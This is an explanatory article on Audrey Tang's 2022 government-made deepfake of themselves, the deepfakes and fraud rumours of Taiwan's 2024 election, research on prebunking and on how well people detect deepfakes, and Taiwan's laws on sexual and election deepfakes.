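# Audrey Tang's public deepfake of themselves and Taiwan's measures against deepfakes

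## The deepfake video of Audrey Tang: how, when and why it was made

Audrey Tang is a Taiwanese programmer and politician who became the country's first Minister of Digital Affairs in August 2022. Before then, when Tang was already in the cabinet, a government science office made a deepfake video in which another person appeared with Tang's face. A deepfake is video, image or sound that someone has made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. Tang commissioned the video, and also appeared in it, to show the public how easy it is to impersonate somebody.

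Tang came to politics from software. The host of George Washington University's East Asia podcast *《東亞熱點》對談* (2020) credited them with work on the programming languages Perl and Haskell and the online spreadsheet EtherCalc, and introduced them as the world's first openly transgender official of ministerial rank. In *Interview with TIME*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), Tang said that the Sunflower Movement occupied parliament in 2014 over a trade agreement with China, and that they joined the cabinet at the end of that year as a young adviser to a minister. In SayIt's *Interview with Ima Sanchís* (2020), they said they became a minister in October 2016. They were first a minister without portfolio, a cabinet member who coordinates work across ministries but heads none. Tang held that post until MODA opened on 27 August 2022, then led MODA until 20 May 2024. English-speaking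 interviewers tend to call both posts "digital minister", which makes it easy to date the video too late.

The video was a face swap, a deepfake that puts one person's face on another person's filmed performance. The popular-science column *深度偽造技術* (*Deepfake Technology*, 2024) describes the usual method. A program called an encoder learns from many photographs of both people what their faces have in common, and compresses each picture into a short description of those shared features. Two other programs, called decoders, learn to turn the descriptions back into pictures, one for each person's face. To make the swap, the operator feeds the compressed pictures of person A into the decoder for person B, which produces B's face with A's expression and head position. The operator repeats this for every frame of the film. This works because both decoders learned from the same encoder, so each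 can process descriptions of the other person's face. Tang has never named the software used for their video, so it was probably made this way, but this is not documented.

In October 2021, Taiwanese police arrested a YouTuber on suspicion of making and selling deepfake pornography of more than 100 public figures. The case caused widespread public concern, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center (2023). The center's reporter 馬, in *Deepfake掀起的新科技犯罪風暴 專家教你4招肉眼破解技巧*, a guide to spotting fakes, credits the case with making Taiwanese society take the technology seriously. Politicians quickly connected deepfakes with China. At a parliamentary committee meeting the following month, a deputy head of the National Security Bureau said that Beijing had been altering videos and photographs of Taiwanese leaders since 2018 (Taipei Times, 2021). In January 2022, the Investigation Bureau announced that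 it was writing software to detect deepfakes before that year's local elections, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan developing software against 'deepfakes' ahead of key elections* (2022).

### How the video was made

The fullest early account comes from a programme that Taiwan's National Education Radio broadcast on 17 July 2022, transcribed in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【新聞真假掰】假訊息與民主政府運作的愛恨情仇* (2022). The host, Huang Chao-hui, mentioned the fake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender and asked whether Tang feared being faked too. Tang replied that a young acquaintance had made the video by deepfaking themselves into Tang, on what Tang understood to be a very ordinary computer, with perhaps less than one or two days of computing. The result could pass for real "to a degree", and Tang thought that with an industrial-grade machine and a few more days, nobody could have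 told the difference.

Tang mentioned on air that they had written a column about it. Its Chinese title, 我的臉與他們的產地, plays on the Taiwanese title of the film *Fantastic Beasts and Where to Find Them*. A rough English version, *My face and where they come from*, is on the website of PDIS, Tang's own office in the cabinet. In it, Tang wrote that they and their "avatar" had recently appeared together in a video produced by what the translation calls the "Office of Science and Technology Association". This is almost certainly the Board of Science and Technology, the government body Tang named two years later in *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

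In *AI against AI*, a 2024 column on fraud, Tang wrote that the performer was an actor with a similar face. Without an explanation, viewers might have thought Tang had simply changed appearance. The deepfake took twelve hours to make on a laptop.

These versions are more compatible than they seem, since twelve hours is less than one or two days. Both figures probably refer to computing time and leave out the filming, the editing and the collecting of pictures of Tang. The accounts are harder to reconcile on who did the work. In PBS's June 2024 interview, *Taiwan’s Fmr. Minister of Digital Affairs on AI, Elections, and China*, Tang said they had deepfaked themselves in front of a monitor. In an undated talk, Tang went further and said, "I personally deepfaked myself". But in another undated conversation Tang spoke of having had "someone deep faking me", which agrees with the radio interview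 and both columns. The commissioned version deserves more trust because it is older, it includes a producer and a performer, and it is hard to see why Tang would have invented an actor. "I deepfaked myself" looks like shorthand for a story Tang had told many times. It may also be partly true, since the real Tang was in the film as well and may have stood beside the screen during the swap.

Accounts of the video's quality also differ. In the talk in which Tang claimed to have done the work personally, they also conceded that the technology "wasn't very good then", whereas according to the 2024 column, viewers took the actor for Tang. Changing standards explain some of this difference, since a swap that impressed people in 2022 would have looked clumsy two or three years later. But every judgement of the likeness comes from Tang or from friends whom Tang quotes, who apparently said that the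 blend of the two faces was prettier than either original.

The choice of actor mattered more than Tang suggests. A face swap replaces the face but leaves the performer's build, hair and posture unchanged, so it is easier to make a convincing one with an actor who already looks like the target. Tang was also easier to fake because, as a minister, they had appeared in years of public footage. The video showed that a government office with a well-chosen actor and a willing subject could produce a passable deepfake of a minister on a laptop. Doing the same to a private citizen with only a handful of photographs online would have been harder with the tools of the time. Neither column nor the radio interview explains where the voice in the video came from. If it was the actor's or Tang's own, the video showed only that Tang's appearance could be faked.

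Tang's consent was unusually broad. On the radio they said they had given up the rights in their own likeness, so anyone may remix their interviews or "wear" a high-resolution 3D scan of them in a virtual world, knowing that Tang will not sue. They compared themselves to Hatsune Miku, the Japanese virtual singer whose character fans use freely. Anyone who meets an Audrey Tang online should therefore assume that it may be somebody else. Government bodies had already taken up the offer, including the Hakka Affairs Council, which turned Tang into a joke image without asking. Tang also thought that a world full of obviously borrowed Tangs made it ridiculous to claim, as one rumour did, that Tang secretly controlled Taiwan's fact-checking groups. Because of the waiver, the deepfake video of a serving minister raised no problem of permission, unlike the pornography case, in which the victims had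 not consented.

### When it appeared

Tang's columns and interviews do not give the day, the venue or the actor's name, so the date has to be inferred from the circumstances.

The video was made no later than 17 July 2022, when a programme was broadcast in which Tang described it. The host introduced Tang as a minister without portfolio who was preparing the new ministry. The programme may well have been recorded earlier. Huang mentioned Twitter's recent change of owner, which suggests a recording date after late April 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy the company. Tang used phrases like "at the time, I remember", which suggests that the video had been made some time before the recording.

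Only the first column helps to establish the earliest date the video could have been made. In it, Tang wrote that the Ministry of Justice had held several seminars and proposed a draft amendment to the criminal law to protect people from sexual and privacy offences. Tang introduced the draft as an answer to "social incidents" with victims, and the obvious candidate is the pornography case of October 2021. If that reading is right, the column was written after the arrest in that case, and in all likelihood the video was also made after it, since Tang called the video recent. *不實影像之刑事規制*, an article on the criminal law of fake images by the law professor 張 (2024), dates the addition of those offences to the Criminal Code to January 2023. The column must be older than that because it describes a draft, but the radio programme already sets a latest date at least as early.

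That leaves a window from October 2021 to mid-July 2022, which Tang's own recollections narrow. Tang dated the video to 2022 in the podcast interview from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and again on PBS, and wrote of "two years ago" in the 2024 column. In the talk with the phrase "I personally deepfaked myself", Tang placed it about two and a half years back and referred to the election "last January". Both remarks would fit a talk in late 2024 or early 2025, which would again put the video in the first half of 2022. These accounts are not independent evidence, because they are all approximate dates from one person's memory. The first half of 2022 is still the best estimate, though the last weeks of 2021 remain possible.

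The video therefore preceded both MODA and the presidential election of January 2024, the latter by at least a year and a half. It is unclear whether it was shown again closer to the vote. Tang said in the podcast that "we repeated that message throughout 2022 and 2023", which could mean a new screening or just more talks and interviews, but they named no occasion. The only description of the video's reach is Tang's remark that it went "reasonably viral", with no count of views.

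### What it was for

In 2022 Tang described the video's purpose almost entirely as media literacy. They said on the radio that the synthetic Tang's message was to verify first and not to forward. Face swapping no longer required money or a special platform, they said, and even a phone could do the computing. People should come to see it the way they see copy and paste or Photoshop. Tang compared this to printing. Text set in metal type once looked like proof because only a print shop could produce it. After the type foundries' fonts became available for download, anybody could fake an old newspaper cutting, and people stopped treating the lettering as evidence that a story was true. Tang concluded that once everyone had tried swapping faces, nobody would put much faith in a swapped face.

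The argument is attractive, but Tang's claim is about people who have made a face swap themselves, and the video only let people watch someone else make one. The column comes closer to closing this gap. According to PDIS, Tang recommended workshops in which citizens use media production tools and learn that anyone can doctor a picture or check a fact. Tang likened the experience to getting an "information vaccine". In this comparison, lockdowns are only passive prevention, and life returns to normal when people have antibodies. The models Tang listed included the Taiwanese volunteer fact-checkers of Cofacts and *Bad News*, a Dutch game in which the player learns how fake news works.

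Researchers call this approach prebunking, which means warning people about a kind of deception, and showing how it works, before they meet it. Debunking corrects a false claim after it has spread. The term "prebunking" was in use by 2022, when Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues published *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and the BBC's development charity. Tang did not use the term in the first column or on the radio, though the vaccine comparison is the same idea. *Conversation with Yasmin Green and Örkesh Dölet*, a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, records a visit to Tang by Jigsaw's head, Yasmin Green, in the autumn of 2023. Green described Jigsaw's prebunking films, which last about 90 seconds. They warn viewers that someone will try to manipulate them, give them a small dose of the false material, and then repeat the warning.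 Tang said that this would of course work in Taiwan and named several civic groups that were already trying something similar. Tang did not mention their own video, which had done much the same thing a year or more earlier. They may have forgotten it, but the omission suggests that the video was not yet as prominent in Tang's story as it became a few months later.

Tang's video was not the first of its kind. In 2018 the American news site BuzzFeed and the actor and director Jordan Peele released a clip in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, until Peele comes into view and is revealed to be imitating Obama. The reporter 劉, in *台灣團隊研究辨識Deepfake影片 深偽技術的正邪之戰開打*, describes the clip's purpose as warning the public that such films could become tools for manipulating opinion. Tang's video has a similar design, in which a famous person's face is placed over a performer's and the deception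 is admitted on screen. But Tang lent their own face, while BuzzFeed and Peele used somebody else's, and Tang's warning came from inside a government. Tang has not said whether the Obama clip gave them the idea.

After the January 2024 election, Tang described the video's purpose differently. They told the podcast's hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, that it was prebunking, made before authoritarians could get deepfake tools, and that it had prepared voters for the campaign. On PBS they again linked it to the election. In the column on fraud, written the same year, Tang called the video an inoculation and then immediately discussed criminals who use AI to pose as celebrities. The emphasis seems to depend on the audience. That doesn't make the later accounts false, since Taiwanese security agencies were discussing deepfakes and elections in the months when the video was made, and Huang's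 question on the radio was about a forged president. But Tang's own statements from 2022 don't mention protecting an election or connect the video with fraud.

In the podcast, the video's main message changed along with its purpose, from building a habit of checking to trusting no video merely because it looks like someone you know. Even a video that answers back should not be trusted unless it has an independent source or a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows who issued it. Harris objected that teaching people about deepfakes also teaches those who want to make them. Raskin thought the deeper problem was that, without a working system of verification, the public can only doubt everything. Claire Wardle, the founder of the research group First Draft, had considered this general distrust the greatest danger of deepfakes in 2019, as 劉 recounts. Tang answered Raskin but did not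 address Harris's objection. Tang said the video's lesson was that "by content alone, one can never tell", so people should look at who is sending something and how that sender behaves.

In the undated talk, however, Tang credited prebunking with the opposite result, saying that people can now "see through a deepfake video at a glance". The two lessons are incompatible, because people who can recognise fakes by eye do not need signatures. Believing they can also leaves people vulnerable once fakes improve, as Tang had predicted from the start that they would. Tang's 2022 advice to check before forwarding supports the more modest lesson, since it makes sense only for viewers who cannot trust their eyes.

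## Deepfakes in the January 2024 election and whether the warning helped

Three candidates ran for president of Taiwan on 13 January 2024. Vice-President Lai Ching-te stood for the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing opposes. Hou Yu-ih stood for the Kuomintang (KMT) and Ko Wen-je for the younger Taiwan People's Party (TPP). Tang's video was about two years old by then.

### The fakes of the campaign

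The earliest prominent fake was a voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. On the evening of 16 August 2023, someone emailed several newsrooms a 58-second recording, supposedly of Ko at an internal party meeting. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023), the sentences were jumbled, but a voice like Ko's says that people were paid 800 Taiwan dollars each (about US$25) to turn out for Lai in the United States. The TPP denied it at once and went to the Investigation Bureau the next day, as Focus Taiwan reported in *TPP reports fake recording of comments by Ko to Investigation Bureau* (2023). On 25 August, nine days after the email, the bureau announced that its detection software rated the recording as very probably a deepfake. Hung, Fu and colleagues write in *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*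 that experts consulted by a fact-checking group were less sure. The American site 404 Media also left the question open in *Taiwan Claims Deepfake Audio Is Defaming a Presidential Candidate*.

In November an obscure YouTube account posted a video in which Lai appears to welcome a joint KMT–TPP ticket. Somebody had cut the word "not" from his remarks of 16 November, so he seems to say the two parties do represent mainstream opinion. The Taiwan FactCheck Center, in *Seeing is not believing*, exposed the edit by comparing the video with the original footage. Lai's lips did not match the words, and experts thought AI tools might have made or altered the voice.

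A video of China's leader, Xi Jinping, spread on TikTok from December. In it, he tells the Taiwanese to cherish their right to vote and not to mess it up. One of the first accounts to post it specialised in mocking Xi, so it probably began as a joke. Other users then added captions presenting it as a sign of Xi's goodwill and his support for KMT and TPP candidates. The fact-checkers traced the pictures to 2018 news footage of Xi discussing talent and innovation, and found a thin line across his forehead where someone had altered the face.

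In its analysis of these three cases, published on 25 December, the center described deepfakes about the election as "still relatively few". The most common form of audiovisual disinformation was cheapfakes, which are misleading footage made with ordinary editing or false captions. Typical examples were old clips and doctored documents presented as proof of false claims. The center gave no totals, but a figure from the research group Taiwan AI Labs, reported by Hung and colleagues, supports its judgement. The group suspected automatic generation in seven (3.5 per cent) of the 200 videos that coordinated Facebook accounts shared most.

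More AI-made material appeared in the last month before the election. *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) describes a video on YouTube and Facebook in which Lai seems to call himself "immoral Lai" and say that his own party is full of scandals. The confession was implausible, no news outlet had reported it, and forensic experts found that the voice was synthetic. A clip of the American congressman Rob Wittman appearing to endorse Lai was harder for Taiwanese viewers to judge, because few of them knew what Wittman sounded like. It spread from TikTok to Reddit, Facebook and the Taiwanese forum PTT in late December. Somebody had dubbed a synthetic voice over footage from a 2022 television interview about Ukraine. The voice did not match Wittman's, and his lips were sometimes out of sync with it.

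Other videos used a computer-generated presenter to read out gossip. One repeated decade-old, unsubstantiated rumours that Lai had mistresses. In *【謠言風向球】選舉傳言新招!*, the center's reporter 陳 examined the 101 Facebook accounts that had posted, shared or commented on the video. Of these, 98 had made their first public post within the same eleven weeks of 2022, and 94 had no public content except a profile picture. 陳 judged that the videos had little influence.

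The largest wave was about the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. From 2 January, fake accounts spread a 318-page document of false accusations called "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen". Few people would read such a book, but GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan's Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* (2024) explains that it served as a script for AI presenters. Zhang's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars* (2024) counted at least 490 YouTube videos that cited it between 4 and 10 January, when YouTube suspended the channels. Zhang linked them to Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts with ties to Chinese law enforcement. An invented presenter isn't a deepfake in the sense of Tang's warning, because it impersonates nobody, and knowing that faces can be swapped doesn't help a viewer judge what it says.

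On 9 January, four days before the vote, accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok simultaneously released an altered version of one of Lai's campaign films. New lip movements and a synthetic voice made him appear to admit to having an illegitimate child. In the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025), the political scientist Austin Wang took the many simplified Chinese characters in the video as a sign of Chinese involvement. On election day, Spamouflage posted a suspected voice clone of Terry Gou, the owner of Foxconn, endorsing one of the candidates. Gou had left the race in November and had made no such statement. YouTube removed the recording before it reached a wider audience, according to Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024).

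### Videos that forensics did not settle

In autumn 2023 a video circulated of a man resembling Vice-Premier Cheng Wen-tsan entering a hotel room with a woman. Cheng denied being the man and told his lawyer to sue for defamation. The Criminal Investigation Bureau tested the footage with two detection programs. Deepware found no sign of a deepfake because the resolution was poor, while Sensity gave a 65 per cent chance that it was one, so the bureau called the result "inconclusive". In the Taipei Times article *Deepfakes pose risk for the election*, Professor Weber Lai gives the figure as 65 per cent in one place and 60 in another.

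Neither result is strong evidence. A program that cannot make out the face will miss a deepfake, and a score of 65 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often genuine footage of that quality gets the same score. The police may also have been testing for the wrong thing. The magazine Mirror Weekly compared two of the circulating clips and concluded that they showed about three different men and at least two women, and that someone had spliced the footage. It could not tell whether anyone had used deepfake software, according to a summary that the user E posted on Cofacts. If the magazine was right, a lookalike and some editing were enough to produce the video, and a deepfake detector would have had nothing to find. Hung and colleagues nevertheless list the Cheng video among the AI fakes, which goes further than the police did.

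The case of the DPP politician Lo Chih-cheng also ended without a public answer. Explicit videos said to show him circulated before the election, and he called them deepfakes by foreign actors. Prosecutors closed the case in August 2024 because the uploaders' internet addresses were abroad and they could not identify them, according to the OECD's *Foreign deepfake video targeting Taiwanese candidate Luo Zhizheng sparks election controversy* (2024). That outcome is not evidence that the footage was real, but it does show how little help an innocent candidate can expect from forensics before polling day. The OECD's *Concerns Over AI Deepfake Detection Capacity Ahead of Taiwan Elections* (2026) records that in July 2026 the lawmaker Hsin-Ying Hsu complained that local police still lacked the means to examine deepfakes.

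### The fraud claims after the count

Lai won with 40.1 per cent of the vote, against 33.5 for Hou and 26.5 for Ko. Cheapfakes that supposedly showed cheating began to spread during the count. In one video, a poll worker takes a stack of ballots out of a large black bag. In another, a woman enters a vote in the wrong candidate's column. Li (2024), in *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud*, found that most of the claims misrepresented normal counting or exaggerated errors that staff had quickly corrected. Klepper and Wu (2024), in *How Taiwan preserved election integrity by fighting back against disinformation*, report that the woman's mistake was real, but that voters in the room noticed it and had it corrected, and whoever edited the clip left that out. The center also found a TikTok video that combined different counting scenes to make it look as though workers were adding votes.

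Tang has described this episode differently, calling the fraud video a "deepfake" in one conversation and saying that, without citizens filming the count, "the deepfake would have won the day". Tang also told visitors in 2024 that the miscounting video on TikTok "doesn't go viral at all", according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Yale University delegation*. But the German Marshall Fund's *Election Interference and Information Manipulation* reports that some of the fraud videos attracted millions of views. *Taiwan's CEC battles misinformation on TikTok* (TVBS News, 2024) reports that the Central Election Commission filed 105 complaints with TikTok about false election content, 95 of them after the vote, and that TikTok had taken down 54 of the posts by 22 January.

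Tang's claim about the remedy is better supported. Taiwanese voters cast paper ballots in person. When voting ends, staff at each polling station count the ballots in public, holding up each one, reading it aloud and recording it. Parties can send monitors, and anyone may film. Tang stressed that influencers from all three camps film the count, so doubters can check footage from someone on their own side. Fact-checkers could therefore identify the polling station in a clip, interview people who had been there and compare the station's records with the official totals. In Hsinchu, they found that staff had indeed added 100 votes too many to two candidates, but that observers caught the error immediately and the final figures were correct, according to Radio Free Asia's *Media Watch*.

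The open count also supplied material for the rumours, since many of the misleading clips came from people filming in polling stations. Nor did it persuade everyone at once. Ko said on 16 January that his party had videos of tampering and vote theft, but softened the claim the next day. TPP legislators were still showing debunked clips at a press event on 24 January, though only to demand stricter procedures. Li writes that the disturbance receded within days, but Radio Free Asia found that many people still seemed to believe the claims in the week after the vote.

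### Did the warning make the difference?

In the undated talk about recognising deepfakes at a glance, Tang also said that the election's deepfakes "had little to no impact on the outcome" and "may have even backfired". Tang credited prebunking, such as their own video. In another conversation Tang was more definite, saying that the accusations of election rigging "all backfired", since Lai won more than 40 per cent of the vote, better than the polls had predicted.

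Lai's beating the polls is weak evidence that the fakes backfired. Most of the rigging videos appeared during or after the count, too late to win him any votes, and a candidate can beat the polls for many reasons. The DPP also lost its parliamentary majority the same day, which the backfire argument would have to explain. Zhang thought voters' discontent with domestic policy and living costs was a likelier cause of that loss than Chinese propaganda.

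The claim of little or no impact is more plausible. Zhang thought the Chinese operations probably had minimal effect, though he added that their effectiveness was hard to judge. Analysts at the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab also left open how much influence had reached voters, according to Taiwan News. The closest thing to a measurement is Wang's study of the altered campaign film. He found no significant effect on public opinion overall, but supporters of Lai's opponents rated him more negatively after the film's mass release on 9 January. Wang compared ratings over time, however, and the film was not the only thing that changed. A forged paternity test had appeared on 7 January, fake accounts mentioned the supposed son more than 13,000 times on 12 January alone, and mainstream media had taken up the story by then. His result may therefore reflect the whole rumour rather than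 the film alone. It still counts against the idea that viewers saw through the fake, because people who already disliked Lai seem to have liked him even less.

Several things besides Tang's video could explain why the fakes failed, if they did. Many were poor or absurd, and they often came from empty accounts with no real audience. Platforms removed some of the rest. Taiwanese voters also had long experience of disinformation. In 2019 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre on democracy, named Taiwan the country most targeted by foreign disinformation, and nearly half of the fraud rumours that fact-checkers debunked in the weeks before the 2024 vote repeated or resembled old ones. The academic report's lead author, Chen-Ling Hung, thinks advance warnings helped, but GIJN reports that she credited warnings by media and civil society in the weeks and months before the vote, not a government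 video from 2022.

Quick corrections are another rival explanation, though Tang partly counts them as prebunking. In an interview with Verfürth, in *Taiwan is standing up to disinformation*, Tang said that an official reply within an hour of a rumour has a "pre-bunking effect" because it reaches most people before the rumour does. This is a reasonable description of what happens to those people, but it stretches the term to cover fast debunking, which makes the success of "prebunking" much harder to dispute. The replies were also not always that fast, as the Investigation Bureau's finding on the Ko recording took more than a week.

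The video may still have helped. Testing this would have required comparing people who had seen it with similar people who had not. Tang has cited no such comparison, nor any viewing figures. In *How Taiwan debunked election deepfakes* (The New World, 2024), the columnist Manda Scott presents voters' mental "antibodies" as an established result, but she offers no evidence independent of Tang's account.

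### What experiments show about such warnings

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested the Obama clip, the deepfake most similar to Tang's video. They showed 2,005 people in Britain one of three versions: a four-second excerpt with the insult to Trump, a longer excerpt that was also deceptive, or the full film with Peele's reveal. They asked whether Obama had really said the insult. People who saw the deceptive excerpts were not significantly more likely to believe that he had, but over a third were unsure, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the reveal. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. The full film therefore cleared up some of the confusion about its own deepfake, but the experiment did not test whether it helped viewers judge later ones, as Tang's claim requires.

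Evidence that prebunking carries over to new material comes mostly from studies of deception other than deepfakes. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, tested short films about manipulative techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising the techniques. The researchers also ran the films as YouTube advertisements and asked 22,632 users a single test question within about a day. Those who had seen a film recognised the technique about 5 percentage points more often, which is a small but useful gain for a cheap advertisement. Scapegoating is visible in the words themselves, though, while a good face swap may have no visible flaw that viewers could learn to spot.

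People are bad at spotting deepfakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024) and found an average accuracy of about 56 per cent, not reliably better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Training and technical aids raised it to about 65 per cent. Today's generators can make better fakes than most of those used in the tests. A single video from 2022 is therefore very unlikely to have taught a whole electorate to recognise deepfakes at a glance. When Taiwanese fact-checkers succeeded, it was mostly by finding the original footage or asking whether the speaker could plausibly have said such a thing, and careful viewers can learn to do both.

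### The cost of teaching doubt

The main objection to warnings like Tang's is that they may make people distrust genuine footage as well. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found this in two survey experiments, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). General warnings made people more inclined to think the political videos they watched were fake, including the real ones, and did not help them tell the two apart.

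Politicians can exploit that doubt. Once people know that fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a benefit the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend. It would be most useful in cases like Cheng's and Lo's, where forensics gives no answer and the public cannot tell an honest denial from a dishonest one. The benefit seems to have limits, though. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested false claims of misinformation on more than 15,000 Americans. The claims won back support when people read about a scandal, but generally not when they saw it on video. That is some reassurance, but it depends on people still trusting video, and warnings and better fakes both erode that trust.

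Tang's answer to Raskin, to trust the source and not the picture, works for an official statement with a digital signature, but not for hidden-camera footage or an anonymous leak, whose makers have good reason not to sign. The January 2024 vote count better illustrates how the idea can work without signatures. A public that had learned to reject all video would have rejected the honest recordings of the count along with the misleading ones. The honest recordings were persuasive because supporters of rival parties had filmed the same ballots from different angles, and a forger would have had to fake all of them consistently and alter the paper records.

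## Taiwan's laws against sexual and election deepfakes

About a year after Tang's video, Taiwan's parliament passed laws against two kinds of deepfake. In January 2023 it made false sexual images a crime, whether or not anyone believes they are real. In May it gave election candidates a way to make platforms remove deepfakes of them. The election law applies only if people could take the fake for real, which makes satire difficult to judge.

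### The crime of false sexual images

Before 2023, no offence quite fitted the pornography case of 2021. Prosecutors could charge defamation or the distribution of obscene material, each with a maximum of two years in prison, and 張 notes that courts also convicted people under the personal-data law. Article 319-4 of the Criminal Code, in force since 10 February 2023, covers anyone who uses computer synthesis or other technology to make a false sexual image of another person, intends others to see it, and could thereby cause harm. The maximum is five years in prison, and a court can add or substitute a fine of up to NT$500,000 (about US$16,000). Distributing such an image carries the same penalty. The maximum rises to seven years and NT$700,000 for people who make or distribute the images for profit, or who sell them. Prosecutors can act without a complaint from the victim.

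In their explanatory note, lawmakers wrote that such images can be hard to tell from real ones, spread easily, and cause victims embarrassment, fear and psychological trauma. They gave the example of putting a victim's face onto someone else's sexual image. The definition of a sexual image includes scenes that the maker has pixelated. But making a fake purely for private use is not an offence under this article, which requires an intention to show the image to others.

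Legal scholars disagree about what the article protects. In *不實性影像罪之保護法益*, 林信銘 proposes a right to sexual privacy, rather than reputation or the general right to privacy. On this view, the victim suffers because others can watch them in a sexual scene they never agreed to. He thinks other deepfakes need a different kind of law because they harm by convincing people of something false. This distinction seems right, since labeling a sexual deepfake "AI-generated" would do little for the person whose face is in it. But his view fits less well with the lawmakers' emphasis on how hard the images are to tell from real ones.

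張 argues that the law seems to treat a virtual injury as worse than an actual one, because secretly filming someone's real intimate parts carries at most three years in prison. The comparison is a little unfair, since the filming offence doesn't require any plan to show the result, and distributing a real sexual image without consent also carries up to five years. His complaint about removal is stronger. A court can order a defendant to take the images down as a condition of release from custody, but this gives it little power over a defendant who was never in custody. Taiwanese authorities also have trouble compelling foreign websites to delete the images.

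### How a candidate can demand removal

The election law does provide for removal. The procedure is in Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act, which governs parliamentary and local elections, and in Article 47-3 of the separate act for presidential elections. The minutes of the 嘉義縣選舉委員會 (2023), the election commission of Chiayi County, reproduce both acts as promulgated on 9 June 2023, and the two articles are practically identical. The version of the first act in force since July 2026 leaves the procedure unchanged. It works as follows:

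1. A candidate or prospective candidate learns that a broadcaster or website is carrying a deepfake of their own voice or image. In a recall vote, the politician facing recall and the lead proposer have the same right. They can apply from the official notice of the vote until the day before polling.
2. The applicant fills in a form, pays a fee and asks the police to examine the material. The law defines a deepfake as a false depiction of the person's words or actions, made with computer synthesis or other technology, that could lead others to believe it is real.
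3. If the police find that it is a deepfake, the applicant sends their report to the broadcaster or platform with a written demand, and a copy to the election commission responsible.
4. The broadcaster then has two days to stop showing the material. A platform has two days to remove it or restrict access to it.
5. Both must keep the material, the details of whoever commissioned it and the usage records for six months, or longer if there is a lawsuit.

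A company that ignores the demand faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (roughly US$6,000 to US$310,000), and further fines if it still does not comply. The fine for failing to keep the records can reach NT$2 million or twice the price of the advertisement.

The two-day limit starts only when the company receives the demand. The article sets no deadline for the police and leaves the details of the examination to the Interior Ministry. A candidate who discovers a fake three days before the vote could therefore follow every step and still be too late.

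The same reform toughened the criminal law. Under Article 104, and Article 90 of the presidential act, spreading harmful falsehoods to get a candidate elected or defeated carries up to five years in prison. The maximum is seven if the offender uses a deepfake of a candidate or of one of the two people entitled to complain in a recall. Acting for profit increases the penalty by up to half and can add a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. Prosecutors do not have to wait for a candidate to apply, but they must prove that intent. Guidance from the Supreme Prosecutors Office (最高檢察署), *2023公職人員選舉罷免法偵查要領彙編* (2023), gives the example of an AI-generated photograph of an explosion at a government building. Even between candidate registration and the eve of the vote, posting it is an election offence only if the person meant to make a candidate lose.

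### Three years without a request

Candidates did not use the removal procedure in its first three years. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) reports that the Central Election Commission had received no requests by May 2026. The commission confirmed the number after Lin urged its open data advisory group to publish it. The figure probably covers only demands to platforms, since applicants must send copies of only these to an election commission. It would not include a candidate who asked the police for an examination and got an inconclusive answer.

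Lin's first explanation is that the law protects too few people for too short a time. The election notice usually appears 40 to 120 days before the vote, so the law did not cover the fake recording of Ko Wen-je, which surfaced five months before the 2024 election. It also did not cover the fakes of Xi Jinping and Congressman Wittman, because neither man was a candidate. The supposed recording of Terry Gou surfaced on polling day, after the period for complaints had ended.

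He also blames the law's definition, which sets no objective standard for how convincing a fake must be and leaves the police, rather than a court, to separate deception from satire. The police also can't always tell whether footage is genuine, as with the video said to show Cheng Wen-tsan. If their result is inconclusive, the candidate has no report to send to the platform.

Another, more practical problem is the lack of equipment at local police stations, which the KMT legislator Hsu Hsin-ying had complained about. According to *揭「AI深偽抹黑」鑑識漏洞* (CNEWS, 2026), Hsu, who was running for magistrate of Hsinchu County, asked how the Criminal Investigation Bureau would cope if a hundred cases arrived on one day in the last week before the vote. With no known requests there was no backlog yet, but a candidate who expected a backlog had good reason not to request an examination. Publishing a denial,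 suing and contacting the platform directly are all quicker than paying for an examination and then giving the platform two more days.

One campaign did invoke the law in September 2026. Advertisements on Facebook and Threads showed Chen Su-yueh, the DPP candidate for magistrate of Changhua County, apparently boasting that she could win lying down. Her team reported the fake to the police and demanded that the platforms remove it within two days (yam News, 2026, *遭深偽AI製作不實影片*). The team displayed a police receipt for the complaint and its own comparison of the footage. The receipt is not the examination report that Article 51-3 requires, which may be why the press was still reporting no requests two weeks later.

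### Free speech and the case for reform

The limits that weaken the procedure also protect free speech. Only the person depicted can complain, only around a vote, and only with a police finding that the material is false. Lin contrasts these limits with a 2024 California law that let candidates, election officials and even voters who had received a deceptive deepfake sue the people who spread it. A federal judge blocked that law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 on free-speech grounds. Nobody has challenged Taiwan's law in court, but nobody has had a reason to, because it has not been used. Concerns about free speech had already stopped a broader Taiwanese proposal. According to *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026), the National Communications Commission drafted a bill to regulate platforms in 2022, but it never reached parliament.

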